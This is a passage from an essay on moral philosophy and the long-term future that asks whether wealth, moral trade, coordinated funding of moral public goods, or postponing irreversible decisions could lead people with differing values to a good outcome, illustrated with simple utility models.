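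Gloor concludes that people partly have to create their values by committing to some of them. But someone who commits early may protect a prejudice, and someone who never commits may reach no conclusion. Gloor therefore suggests that people reflect longer when they don't yet understand the alternatives. This is sensible advice for an individual, but it gives no reason to expect different people to reach the same values through reflection.

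### Whether wealth would make people altruistic

People might become much more altruistic just by becoming rich, without changing their values. A second car usually adds less to someone's life than the first, whereas the thousandth malaria net can help a child as much as the first. So as people get richer, they may run out of good ways to spend money on themselves before they run out of good ways to help others.

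Suppose someone with wealth *W* spends *x* on herself and gives away *y*, and that her utility is

$$U = \ln(x) + ay, \qquad x + y = W.$$

If she spends *x* dollars on herself, an extra dollar for herself adds 1/*x* to her utility, while an extra dollar given away always adds *a*. She therefore spends on herself until 1/*x* falls to *a*, at *x* = 1/*a*, and gives away the rest. If *a* is one millionth per dollar, she stops spending on herself at $1 million.

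| Wealth | Spends on herself | Gives away |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $500,000 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | 99.9% |

Her concern for others is the same in every row. Someone who cares a hundredth as much would keep the first $100 million but still give away 90% of a $1 billion fortune. If the model is right and technology makes people vastly richer, small differences in altruism will hardly matter.

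Real billionaires don't behave like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return would give them $800 billion a year, and they donate about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that return. The comparison is imperfect because the model has no savings, while billionaires reinvest much of the other 94%, and some may give it away later. But if most of them wanted to help others as much as the woman in the example does, they would probably be giving far more already.

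Some selfish wants may also never run out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might want twice as many years of bliss, more galaxies, or bigger monuments than their rivals have. Suppose the woman can also spend *z* dollars on something like this, and each dollar adds *s* to her utility:

$$U = \ln(x) + sz + ay.$$

If *s* is slightly larger than *a*, she spends every dollar beyond her ordinary needs on monuments, however rich she becomes. Wealth then increases altruism only in people who already prefer altruism to the selfish want that is hardest to satiate. Her giving also doesn't have to be impartial, since *y* could be money for her religion or nation.

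Altruists might instead come to own more of the world because they are patient. Someone who wants to help future people has a reason to save, so her wealth may grow faster. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth and theirs grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%, they will own about a third after 200 years. But this process favours anyone who is patient, including people who save for the glory of their own descendants. It is also slow, and people may make the most important decisions about advanced AI much sooner.

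### Trading when values differ

If people don't converge, they may still be able to make agreements that each of them prefers. Philosophers call this moral trade. A simple example is one person agreeing to recycle if another stops littering. In a much larger example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, most people might be happy with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where. If the minority gets the other galaxies, both groups get almost everything they want. Similarly, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, provided this was cheap.

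Trade works less well when each group wants as much as possible of a different thing. If two groups each own half of the resources, even a perfect compromise can at most double what each would get alone. Trade also helps only those who have something to offer, so if a few people hold all the power and none of them is impartial, nobody will bargain on behalf of animals or future people.

The biggest weakness is that people can make threats as well as offers. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can exploit his compassion by threatening to torture animals unless he gives her what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help people keep their promises. The same technology could also help people commit to carrying out threats.

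### Paying for shared goods together

People might also share a goal that none of them cares about enough to pay for alone. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor call such goals moral public goods. Reducing poverty in distant countries is one example, if many people want it for moral reasons.

In one thought experiment, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations hardly at all. Acting alone, each chooses simulations. But if everyone chooses the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for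 her than one galaxy of her own simulations.

In general, if *N* people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at a fraction *m* of a dollar spent on themselves, they all gain by contributing whenever

$$Nm > 1.$$

This is the public goods game again, with the same temptation to let everyone else pay.

In a second example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally. Each has basic needs, a strong wish for simulations of themselves, and a tiny concern for the shared good. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good. If they coordinate, they instead spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on the shared good. A dictator with the same preferences and all the money would spend nothing on the shared good. This gives people who want an impartial future a reason to spread power widely.

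The main weakness is free-riding. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if 90% join, but each person may hope that enough others will sign without them. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor calculate what would happen with 100 million people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.001% of a dollar spent on themselves. If the contract took effect, each would gain $900 in value for every dollar they paid, but the chance of it taking effect would be only 0.001%. They therefore think governments should tax people to fund shared goods, which requires someone with the power to collect the tax.

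Another possible solution needs no government. If a person believes that many similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose as she does, her decision to contribute is evidence that they will contribute too. That could give her a reason to contribute, but only if she thinks she should act on such evidence when she can't affect what those minds do, and many decision theorists think she shouldn't.

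Even perfect coordination might not produce impartial results. A nationalist who values a benefit to her country 100 times as much as a benefit to the world would rather join with 1 billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people, because 100 × 1 billion is ten times 1 × 10 billion. People might also agree on something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. And some may donate a fixed share of their income however much good it does, as many donors seem to do today, so making the shared good cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more on it.

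### Keeping options open

A proposal could also postpone decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as giving an AI permanent goals or dividing up space. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one commenter argues for pausing AI development now, so that people can work out how to make AI systems good at moral reasoning before they start giving advice. A reply suggests that pausing two years later might be ten times as useful, because more capable AI could help with the work, but notes that arguing about the best moment could make any pause less likely.

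Delay hurts people whom an earlier decision would have helped, and it requires somebody to stop those who refuse to wait. Delay could also make agreement harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who still lack ordinary comforts may settle for a bargain that provides those comforts, whereas very rich people may want a share of everything else. If reflection makes people's values diverge, they may also have less in common after a long delay than they do now.
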